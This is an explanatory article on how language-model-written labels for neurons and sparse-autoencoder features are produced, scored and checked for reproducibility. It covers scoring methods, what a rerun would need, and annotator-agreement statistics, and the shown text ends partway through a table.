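# Reproducible annotation pipelines for mechanistic interpretability claims

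## What is labelled inside a model, and what a label claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the parts inside a trained neural network to work out how it produces its outputs. Developers set up a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well, but they don't design the parts by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of understanding the network into three steps: split it into components, describe what each component does, and test the description.

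The description is usually a short text label, such as "Arabic script" or "days of the week". Large models have too many components for people to label one by one, so language models now write and grade most of the labels, while people set the rules and check samples. To judge whether these labels can be reproduced, it helps to know first what is being labelled and what a reader can infer from the label.

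### Neurons, attention heads and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Some of these numbers are the outputs of neurons, which add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the sum. A neuron is active, or "fires", when its output is high. Layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

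Many neurons and attention heads are hard to label, even though they are the obvious candidates because engineers built them in. They are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that no short label fits, because it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few concepts matter at any one token.

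If superposition is right, the thing to label is the combination. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that looks for such combinations. It rewrites the model's activations **x** at a token as

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a direction in the space of activations, and fᵢ(**x**) is a number, zero or above, for how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards a close match to **x** and penalises large values of fᵢ, so most of them end up at zero. Each direction with its strength is a feature. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, and found fewer than 300 active on an average token. The rewriting loses something. Sharkey and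 colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A feature's label therefore describes a piece of an approximation to the model.

Feature A/1/3450 from Bricken and colleagues is labelled "Arabic script". It fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use that script. The model splits many Arabic letters, such as ث, into two tokens, and the feature then typically fires only on the second. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, has many labels of this kind. GPT-4o mini wrote "Arabic characters or elements related to Arabic script" for a feature of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and the site shows "various forms of the Arabic script" for a feature of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The site records which method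 and which language model produced each label.

### How labelling began

Researchers wrote the earliest labels by collecting the images that activated a neuron most strongly and describing what they had in common. They found units in image networks that respond to table lamps or to bicycle wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead used a fixed list of about 1,200 visual concepts, which people had already marked in a large set of images. For each unit, it compared the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent with the regions marked for each concept, and divided the area they shared by the total area covered by either. The concept with the highest ratio became the label if that ratio exceeded 0.04. The method cannot find a concept that is missing from the list. Its label can also differ from a person's description, as when it labelled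 one unit "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". On units for which raters had endorsed a human label, people accepted between 37 and 71 per cent of the method's labels, depending on the layer, while a second group of raters accepted 76 to 91 per cent of the human labels.

MILAN, a method introduced by Hernandez and colleagues (2022) in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describes units in free text instead of choosing labels from a list. Three crowd workers described each of about 20,000 units from seven vision models, and an automatic labeller learned from these descriptions to describe new units. It searches for a description that is probable given the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly but improbable for units in general, which discourages phrases that would fit any unit. The results resembled human descriptions more closely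 than Network Dissection's labels did. However, MILAN wrote "noodle dishes" for a unit that a person had described as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", and Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) extended neuron labelling to language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. At OpenAI, they had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of an older OpenAI model. A language model then used each label to predict when the neuron would fire. The label's score measured how closely these predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The vast majority of labels scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those people wrote.

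GPT-2 dates from 2019, and much of the labelling work has since moved to SAE features, larger models and newer explainers (the language models that write labels). For example, in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) examined labels that Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite had written for features of Gemma-3-27B. The error rates from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of how good labels are today. The ways those labels went wrong are still relevant, because they follow from what people take a label to mean.

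### Four readings of one label

Someone who sees "Arabic script" attached to a feature could take it in at least four ways:

1. *Sensitivity*: the feature is active when the text is in Arabic script.
2. *Specificity*: the feature is active on nothing else.
3. *Effect*: the feature changes the output in a matching way, here by making Arabic characters more likely.
4. *Representation*: the feature is the model's own representation of the concept "Arabic script".

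Bricken and colleagues tested the sensitivity, specificity and effect of A/1/3450 separately, with different results. Sensitivity is good but incomplete. In a random sample of texts, the feature did not fire on any of the five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature fired there instead. Specificity depends on how strongly the feature fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25 per cent where the feature is barely active and 98 per cent where its activation exceeds 5.

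The same pattern appears in a better-known feature, the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations fall almost entirely on mentions of the bridge, in phrases such as "to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset", while weaker ones also fall on other monuments and similar bridges. The online critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so a name taken from the strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations affect the model's output more and so matter more for understanding it, which partly answers the objection. That seems right when the goal is to explain an output. But if the feature were used to detect when a given topic comes up, its weak activations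 would cause false alarms unless the threshold were high.

A high score does not guarantee that text fitting a label will activate the neuron, or that text activating the neuron will fit the label. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored 0.8 or more in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They wrote new sentences containing words that fit each label, and separately searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron. They found that 64 per cent of the strings that fit the label activated the neuron, and half of the strings that activated the neuron fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

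Huang and colleagues show how this can happen. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used five texts on which the neuron fired most strongly and five drawn at random. The error can be detected only if at least one of the random texts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all texts contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the faulty label would go undetected about 99.5 per cent of the time, and could receive a perfect score although it is wrong about half of what it covers.

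A list of the texts on which a component fires does not show what effect the component has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. To learn about effects, researchers have to intervene in the model. Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero and found that the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. For *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic turned up the bridge feature, and the model's answers began to focus on the bridge. Huang and colleagues swapped neuron values between inputs and found no evidence that the neurons behind the high-scoring GPT-4 labels played the causal role that the labels suggest. Two features may also be active on the same prompt while only one contributes to the answer, as a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits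 Thread points out. Standard descriptions do not distinguish the two. Some labels avoid the ambiguity by naming the effect. "Say smile", from another Transformer Circuits Thread post, is a label for a feature that makes words about smiling more likely.

The claim that a model represents a concept is the hardest to support and perhaps the easiest to make by mistake. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, use refusal as their example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the model represents refusal there, because an earlier computation could be driving both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations makes the model refuse, this shows one way to control refusal under the conditions tested, and there may be others.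 Automatic labels are usually worded as if the feature *is* the concept, although the usual evidence shows only that the description predicts when the feature is active on new text. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

### Three senses of "reproducible"

A claim that labels are reproducible can be just as ambiguous. In the narrowest, computational sense, it means that the same code, run again on the same inputs, gives the same labels and scores. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked part of this for Neuronpedia by running a frozen version of the scoring code on 2,030 stored runs, and recovered the order of the test items in every run. Test items are easier to reproduce than labels because ordinary software builds them. A language model may word its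 label differently when asked twice, and its provider may withdraw the model.

A more demanding sense of reproducibility requires a second team, working independently from the same written instructions, to arrive at the same labels. Instructions alone do not guarantee this. When Karne asked pairs of native speakers to judge whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning and sounded natural, the English pair agreed perfectly and the Serbian pair only moderately, although the task was the same.

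In the third sense, a conclusion is reproducible if it holds when the model, data or annotator changes. The Arabic feature held up when Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random starting point and ran the SAE procedure again. They found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with the original. Other conclusions have held up less well. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

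Karne's main experiment shows how a label that looks sound can fail in this sense. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so the same sentence can appear in both. Karne took features that fired on an English sentence and on a Russian paraphrase of it, kept those whose labels described a topic or meaning, and checked whether they also fired on the Serbian versions. They failed to fire on the Serbian up to four times as often as on an English rewording, and on Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin. The pattern held for labels from both explainers. Karne notes that the fourfold figure is an upper bound, because the selection favoured features that work in English and Russian. Anthropic reports that the bridge feature does fire on discussions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek, but a reader can't tell from a label alone whether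 its feature works across languages.

### Reliability and validity

The terms "reliability" and "validity", from measurement theory, help keep these problems apart. A measurement is reliable if it stays the same when arbitrary choices change, such as who does the measuring or which examples they draw. It is valid if it captures what it is supposed to. Label scores already have trouble with reliability. Van der Ben and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the choice of text corpus, sampling method, explainer and prompt wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAEs that the scores are meant to compare.

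Fixing that would not be enough, as an example from Chen's study shows. In one common test, a language model sees a label and a series of short texts with some tokens marked, and judges whether the label describes the marked tokens. The feature is active in only some of the texts. Chen noticed that the software marks more tokens in the inactive texts, 3.6 on average against 1.9 in the active ones. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in the inactive texts, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels and 0.5 for guessing.

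If the counting rule were used to grade labels, it would be perfectly reliable, giving the same grade on every rerun and in every laboratory. But it would have no validity as a measure of label quality. The calculation does not use the label, so the grade would stay the same if someone replaced "Arabic script" with "types of cheese". Changing the pipeline's settings might not expose the flaw, because a cue that is present in every setting adds no variation to the scores. Chen does not show that the language models relied on the mark count, and says that published rankings of features may well stand. But the result undermines the practice of treating a high score alone as evidence that the label is right.

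## How a semi-automated labelling pipeline works

The conclusions an autointerpretability score can support depend on the steps that produced it. Most pipelines run text through the model and record when each feature is active, show some of the active snippets to an explainer, which writes a label, and then use a scorer to check whether the label predicts activity on other snippets. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source version, released as a software library called delphi, that several later studies build on. One feature reported in the paper is a useful example because it got two quite different labels when a single setting changed.

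### From a corpus to a label

Which features get a label depends on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens from the RedPajama-v2 text collection through the model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded each feature's activation. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the features never fired. This fell to 5 per cent with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. On the Pile, a collection closer to the training data, it was 1 per cent even with 256-token stretches.

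Some settings at this step are easy to leave out of a write-up. One is how to treat the start marker at the beginning of each stretch of text. Paulo and colleagues discarded the activations on this marker for the Gemma models because they had learned in private correspondence that the SAEs they used had not been trained on it. Another is the threshold above which a feature counts as active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* used 0.1 for features of Pythia-160M and 100 for features of Apertus-8B, because the two models' activations are on very different scales.

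Next, the software picks the snippets to show the explainer. Paulo and colleagues use 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. They compared three ways of choosing them: taking the snippets with the strongest activations, drawing at random from all active snippets, and drawing equal numbers from each band of activation strength (stratified sampling).

For the example feature, the strongest snippets led to a label about buffers, meaning something that "separates, shields, or protects one thing from another". Snippets from the whole range of strengths led to a label that also covers "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The feature seems to respond to the letters "buff" at least as much as to the idea of a buffer. A scorer using the labels to tell active snippets from inactive ones was right 93 per cent of the time with the broader label and 74 per cent with the narrower one.

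The strongest snippets are sometimes the better choice, though. For a feature that fires on descriptions of food and leftovers, they produced a label that let the scorer reach 89 per cent accuracy. Snippets from the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 54 per cent, barely better than guessing. Across more than 500 features, labels from the whole range scored higher on average. Labels from the strongest snippets were better at ruling out inactive text but missed more of the weak activations. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) draws at random from the 1,000 sentences with the strongest activations, about 0.001 per cent of its corpus, so that a few outliers do not determine the label.

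The explainer then receives the snippets and instructions. In delphi, double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each snippet gives their strengths. The explainer should write a short description of the common pattern and may skip uninformative snippets. Puri and colleagues' prompt is stricter. The explainer must focus on the marked tokens and ignore any words after them, since the model has not yet processed those words when the feature fires. If the sentences have no common theme, the explainer should return "NO CONCEPT FOUND". A feature without a clear pattern could therefore get a vague label in delphi and no label in Puri and colleagues' pipeline.

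### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The scorer needs fresh snippets, some active and some inactive. When comparing labelling methods, Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each per feature, taking ten active snippets from each tenth of the range of activation strengths. Inactive snippets are harder to choose well because random text seldom contains the near misses that would expose a faulty label such as "year 2000 and 2001". Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for such counterexamples among snippets that activate similar features.

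The oldest of the common scores is simulation, which OpenAI used in 2023. It is the Pearson correlation between the activations sₜ that the scorer predicts for each token and the true activations aₜ, where s̄ and ā are their averages:

r = Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)(aₜ − ā) / √[ Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² · Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² ]

The result is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 if the two are unrelated. A label scores well only if it helps the scorer find the right tokens, and a short label often doesn't contain enough information for that. In Paulo and colleagues' study, a label about web addresses that contain query parameters scored only 0.19, because the scorer could not tell which part of an address would activate the feature.

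Detection is a more lenient test, as well as a cheaper one. The scorer reads the label and a snippet and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active snippets answered "yes" + share of inactive snippets answered "no")

Suppose the scorer gets the narrower buffer label with 50 active and 50 inactive snippets, and answers "yes" to 42 of the active ones and 9 of the inactive ones. It is right on 42/50 = 0.84 of the active snippets and 41/50 = 0.82 of the inactive ones, so the balanced accuracy is 0.83.

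Publishing only the 0.83 hides which kind of error the label produces. The 8 active snippets with a "no" make the feature fire although the label does not cover them, perhaps because they are about Buffy, so they count against specificity. The 9 inactive snippets with a "yes" fit the label but do not activate the feature, so they count against sensitivity.

The figure is also a poor guide to how well the label would work on ordinary text, where active snippets are rare. If one snippet in a thousand is active, a million snippets include 1,000 active ones, of which the scorer would find 840. But it would also answer "yes" to 18 per cent of the other 999,000, giving about 180,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 200 of its "yes" answers would be correct.

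Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, use a much smaller test. For each of 1,000 features, the scorer sees 14 sequences in shuffled order:

- 10 drawn at random
- 2 with the strongest activations
- 2 drawn with a probability that rises with activation strength

GPT-4o mini judges the sequences, and the score is the share of its answers that are correct. Four of the 14 sequences are active and the random ones are nearly always inactive, so a scorer that always answered "no" would get 10 of 14 right and score 0.71, though its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. A detection score of 0.71 can thus mean a fairly good label in one study and a useless one in another. One changed answer out of 14 moves a feature's score by 0.07, so the test is better suited to averaging over many features, as the benchmark does, than to judging a single label. *Building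 Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports detection as the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the answers separate active from inactive snippets. This equals balanced accuracy if the scorer answers only yes or no.

Fuzzing is the marked-token test on which Chen's counting rule did so well without a label. It uses the same formula as detection. In some snippets the marked tokens activated the feature, and in others they did not. Comparing fuzzing with detection can show what is wrong with a label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires on words such as "is" in sentences like "This is needed because". Its label is about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scores 0.9 on fuzzing because it describes the right kind of word, but only 0.43 on detection because nearly any text contains such verbs and the label does not describe the contexts in which the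 feature fires.

Paulo and colleagues also introduced two scores that need no yes-or-no answers. Surprisal scoring measures how much better a language model predicts a snippet when given the label. Embedding scoring converts the label and the snippets into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. Both then check whether active snippets score higher than inactive ones. To test which scores track human judgement, the team had people rate on a four-point scale how well 81 labels described 700 snippets in total. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. The ratings cover only the snippets people saw, so a high correlation does not mean that a score catches problems on other text.

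### The FADE measures

Puri and colleagues argue that any single score will miss some problems, and FADE combines four: clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. Pair each text that expresses the labelled concept with each text that doesn't, and let P be the share of pairs in which the feature is more active on the text that expresses it. The score is

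G = |2P − 1|

so it is 1 if the feature separates the two groups completely and 0 if it does no better than a coin toss.

Clarity and responsiveness differ in where their texts come from. For clarity, a language model writes new texts from the label, and random sentences serve as the comparison. This tests sensitivity, since the texts fit the label whether or not the feature responds to them. For responsiveness, the texts come from the corpus, 50 from those that activate the feature most and 450 from lower ranges of activation. A language model rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The calculation leaves out texts rated 1.

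Purity uses the same ratings to test specificity. Rank the texts from the strongest activation to the weakest and go down the list. At each text that expresses the concept, work out what share of the texts so far express it. Purity is the average of these shares, known as average precision:

AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

where pⱼ is that share at position j and rⱼ is the fraction of all concept texts found by then. For example, take five texts with activations 9, 7, 5, 2 and 0, of which the ones at 9, 7 and 2 express the concept. Purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. Responsiveness is lower. The feature is more active on the concept text in five of the six pairs, which gives |2 × 5/6 − 1| = 0.67. An unrelated text with a high activation lowers both scores, but purity penalises it more the nearer it is to the top of the list.

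One feature in the study fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the corpus sentences that strongly activate the feature do contain a belt. Clarity is low because a language model's sentences about belts will mostly be about clothing. The problem seems to be common with SAE features. On Gemma 2 2B, SAE features had higher responsiveness and purity than neurons but lower clarity (0.57 against 0.67). Puri and colleagues also found a cluster of features whose labels were roughly right but too imprecise to produce text that would activate them.

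The measures can also differ from simulation scores. Puri and colleagues took another team's labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and selected the 10 per cent with the best simulation scores. These had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and their purity was worse, meaning that the neurons fired on more unrelated text.

The formula for G leaves open how to treat ties, which matters for a rerun. SAE features are at zero on most texts, so many pairs are ties, and the published formula counts a pair only if the concept text has the higher activation. Taken literally, the formula would give a feature that stayed at zero on every text P = 0 and a perfect score of 1. Counting each tie as half a win would give it a score of 0. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on writing labels in a structured language, shows that other researchers do reimplement these measures, so a rerun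 needs the code as well as the formula.

### Tests on newly written text

When a feature fails to fire on text written from its label, either the label or the feature could be at fault. "Belt" is a poor label for a feature that works well. But a feature can also be unreliable, and fire on some texts of a certain kind while ignoring others that look just the same. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two by leaving out the label. They collect 15 snippets that activate a feature, ask GPT-4.1 mini to write 10 new texts like them, and run these through the model. The score is simply

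feature sensitivity = new texts that activate the feature / new texts written

This measures the feature, not the label. It estimates how sensitive the feature would be with a perfect description. In early experiments, Tian and colleagues also added an automatic label to the prompt. The new texts then activated the feature less often, and the team had the impression that the labels were sometimes too general.

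Their main test used an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With ten texts per feature, some of these low rates could be due to chance. A feature with a true firing rate of 80 per cent would fire on five or fewer of its ten texts about 3 per cent of the time. But most features fired on more than 80 per cent of their texts, so chance is unlikely to explain all the low rates.

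A more serious worry is that GPT-4.1 mini wrote texts that did not express what the feature was supposed to detect. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with snippets that activate the feature, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the real snippets, compared with 83 per cent of texts that did activate it. This is good evidence that the failures came from the features rather than the texts, although at least one annotator was an author.

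The results cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled features. The team excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets, and those that often stopped firing when a snippet was cut to about 20 tokens. The results therefore mostly omit features that depend on longer contexts, which may well be harder to label.

### Scores for effects

All of these tests concern the text that activates a feature, not its effect on the output. FADE's faithfulness measure multiplies the feature's activation by factors between −50 and 50 while the model continues 50 random texts, and a language model rates how many of the continuations express the labelled concept. With R₀ as the share when the feature is at zero and R_max as the largest share at any factor,

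faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

If the concept appears in 2 per cent of continuations with the feature at zero and in 20 per cent at the best factor, faithfulness is 0.18/0.98, or about 0.18. A feature that suppresses a concept scores low, because a rare concept can hardly become rarer. Puri and colleagues also note that they do not check whether the altered continuations still make sense.

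Paulo and colleagues take a similar approach with what they call intervention scoring. A language model reads text produced with the feature altered and text produced normally, and the score is how much more probable it finds the label after the altered text:

S = average log p(label | altered text) − average log p(label | normal text)

They compare features only at equal intervention strengths, because a strong enough intervention will make almost any model repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to describe. One feature they found makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text it fires on has no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. A pipeline that discarded labels with low detection scores would lose features like this one.

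No score described here tests whether a feature is the model's own representation of a concept.

### What to save for a rerun

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which found that scores are sensitive to many of these choices, proposes a minimum checklist for papers: the corpus, the way of sampling examples, the number of independent draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. That would help readers compare two papers, but it is not enough to repeat either of them. It doesn't ask for the scorer, for example, which that study kept fixed. A rerun needs more:

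| Step | Choices that could have been different | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Text collection, length of stretches, treatment of start markers | The dataset version and the exact texts |
| Activations | Model, SAE, threshold for "active" | The exact weights and the activation at each token |
| Sampling | Strongest, random or stratified; number of snippets | The chosen snippets and the random seed |
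| Explainer | Model, instructions, worked examples | The full prompt, the dated model version and the raw reply |
| Test items | Number and source of active and inactive snippets, placing of marks | The items in the order shown, with the right answers |
| Scorer | Model, instructions, items per prompt | The full prompt and every answer |
| Score | Formula, treatment of ties and failed replies | The code and the counts behind the score |

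The scorer's individual answers are worth storing. If a provider withdraws the scorer, nobody can run that step again, but anyone with the answers can still recompute the score, try a different formula, or look at the snippets the scorer got wrong.

### Where people come in

People make many of their decisions before the pipeline runs, when they write the instructions. For example, Puri and colleagues tell the rating model to choose the lower rating when it is uncertain. This affects the score because a borderline text rated 1 drops out of the calculation, but one lowered to 0 counts as a text without the concept.

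Ratings are also least consistent for borderline texts. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini matched 93 per cent of GPT-4o's 0s and 79 per cent of its 2s, but only 45 per cent of its 1s. Leaving out the 1s therefore makes the scores less noisy, but the scores then provide little information about texts that partly fit a label, where a person might most want to know what the feature does.

Mistakes in instructions can also spread from one study to the next. In delphi's detection test, the scorer has to decide which snippets have the described property, but the prompt also includes an instruction to return 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although no tokens are marked in this test. The sentence appears to be left over from the fuzzing prompt. The detection prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also contains it. The mistake may not affect the answers, but readers can notice it only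 because both papers include their full prompts.

People can also step in after the language models have finished. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses labels to find the kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It represents each word in a large corpus by 768 numbers for the word in its context and two for the probabilities that the two models gave it, and trains an SAE with 3,000 features on these numbers. A feature picks out a group of words in similar contexts, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were". The features come from outside the models under study, but the labelling works the same way as it does for features inside a model.

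For each feature, Tjuatja and Neubig take up to 50 words with the strongest activations and remove those that are weak compared with the strongest, using a cutoff they call "somewhat arbitrary". They drop features with fewer than ten active words and features on which the two models hardly differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judges whether the remaining words form a coherent group and, if so, writes a label. In a second pass, it rechecks the label against the examples and keeps it, replaces it or declares the group incoherent. Finally, Tjuatja and Neubig review the results themselves, rewriting labels that are slightly wrong and discarding features if the label fits fewer than ten of the examples or the group makes no sense.

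This saves a lot of work and focuses human effort where it is most likely to be needed. But the checks are not independent. The second pass uses the same model as the first, so it may well repeat the same mistakes. Tjuatja and Neubig see the model's label before forming their own opinion, and no second person judges the same features separately. Claude's judgements also affected the features themselves, because the number of groups it found coherent was one of the things they considered when choosing the SAE's settings.

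The final list of labels is likely to be better than what Claude produced, but for the same reason it can't be used to judge how good Claude's labels were. To judge them, another team would need Claude's original label for every feature, its verdict on the second pass and the authors' decision, including for discarded features.

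## Measuring agreement between annotators

Checking a pipeline's labels usually means comparing two sets of answers, such as a person's and a language model's. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. For example, if two annotators independently judge whether each of 100 labels fits its feature and give the same answer for 90 of them, their agreement is 90 percent.

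Two annotators can agree on most labels without looking at the features. If each answered "yes" to a random 90 labels out of 100, they would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Most measures of inter-annotator agreement therefore compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

### Cohen's kappa and the prevalence problem

The best-known of these measures is Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960:

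κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator gave the same share of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Two batches of labels with the same percent agreement can have very different kappas. In both rows below, the annotators disagree on 10 labels, and each annotator says "yes" to five of those.

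| Batch | Both "yes" | Both "no" | pₒ | pₑ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most labels fit | 85 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Half the labels fit | 45 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The 0.44 is low partly because of the prevalence problem, in which kappa falls when one answer is much more common than the other. But it also reflects a real weakness. In the first batch, each annotator said "no" to 10 labels, and only 5 of those labels were the same. The two annotators are therefore not catching bad labels consistently, though the low kappa matters less if the aim is to estimate how many labels are good overall.

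The first kappa also depends heavily on a few labels. If the annotators had disagreed on two of the five labels that both rejected, kappa would have dropped from 0.44 to 0.27. The same change in the second batch would have lowered kappa only from 0.80 to 0.76. Labelling studies are likely to have this problem when a pipeline discards weak labels before people see them, as Tjuatja and Neubig's does.

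Some researchers switch to another coefficient. *OLAF* (Imran and Zaman, 2026), a proposed framework for language-model annotation in software engineering research, lists Gwet's AC1 among the options. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" answers. AC1 is 0.88 for the first batch and 0.80 for the second, which reverses the order of the two batches. Neither definition of chance is clearly right, so a paper should publish the four counts (both "yes", both "no" and the two kinds of disagreement) to let readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

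### Ratings, larger groups and missing answers

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which is a poor fit for ordered ratings such as the 0, 1 and 2 that Puri and colleagues use for absent, partly present and clearly present concepts. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼoᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼeᵢⱼ

where oᵢⱼ is the observed share of items that one annotator rates i and the other j, eᵢⱼ is the share to expect by chance, and wᵢⱼ is the penalty, often (i − j)². Suppose two annotators disagree on 20 of 100 texts, and each gives 35 zeros, 30 ones and 35 twos. Plain kappa is 0.70 wherever the disagreements fall. With squared penalties, weighted kappa is 0.86 if they are all between neighbouring ratings, but 0.43 if they are all between 0 and 2. Using |i − j| instead would give 0.78 and 0.56, so a paper needs to state its weights.

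Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree. If five annotators split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree and the share is 0.6. The average of these shares replaces pₒ, and pₑ is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all annotations. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses a set of climate articles on which pairs of annotators agreed 79 per cent of the time and Fleiss' kappa was 0.57.

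Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of answers for every item, though not from the same people. Krippendorff's alpha drops this requirement:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between answers to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between answers drawn from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, so alpha works for categories, ordered ratings and numbers. An item with only one answer drops out, but items with two or more count even if some annotators skipped them. Alpha therefore suits coding claims in published papers, where some annotators may not read every paper.

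Numerical scores, such as autointerpretability scores from repeated runs, call for the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses two versions. ICC(1,1) is for repeated random draws of examples, where the first draw for one feature has no particular connection to the first draw for another. ICC(2,1) is for settings such as the choice of explainer, where each explainer labels every feature. ICC(2,1) is lower when one explainer's labels score consistently higher than another's.

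ICC estimates can fall below zero. For simulation scores of Pythia-160M features, the ICC across random draws was −0.02 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04), so there was no detectable agreement between draws on which features score well.

Like kappa, the ICC depends on which features are in the sample. If a feature's score has a variance of 0.01 between runs, and the variance between features is 0.03, the ICC is 0.75. If a researcher keeps only high-scoring features, and the variance between them falls to 0.01, the ICC drops to 0.5 even though the scoring is no noisier.

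| Answers | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or categories, two annotators | Cohen's kappa | The counts for each pair of answers |
| Ordered ratings, two annotators | Weighted kappa | The weights |
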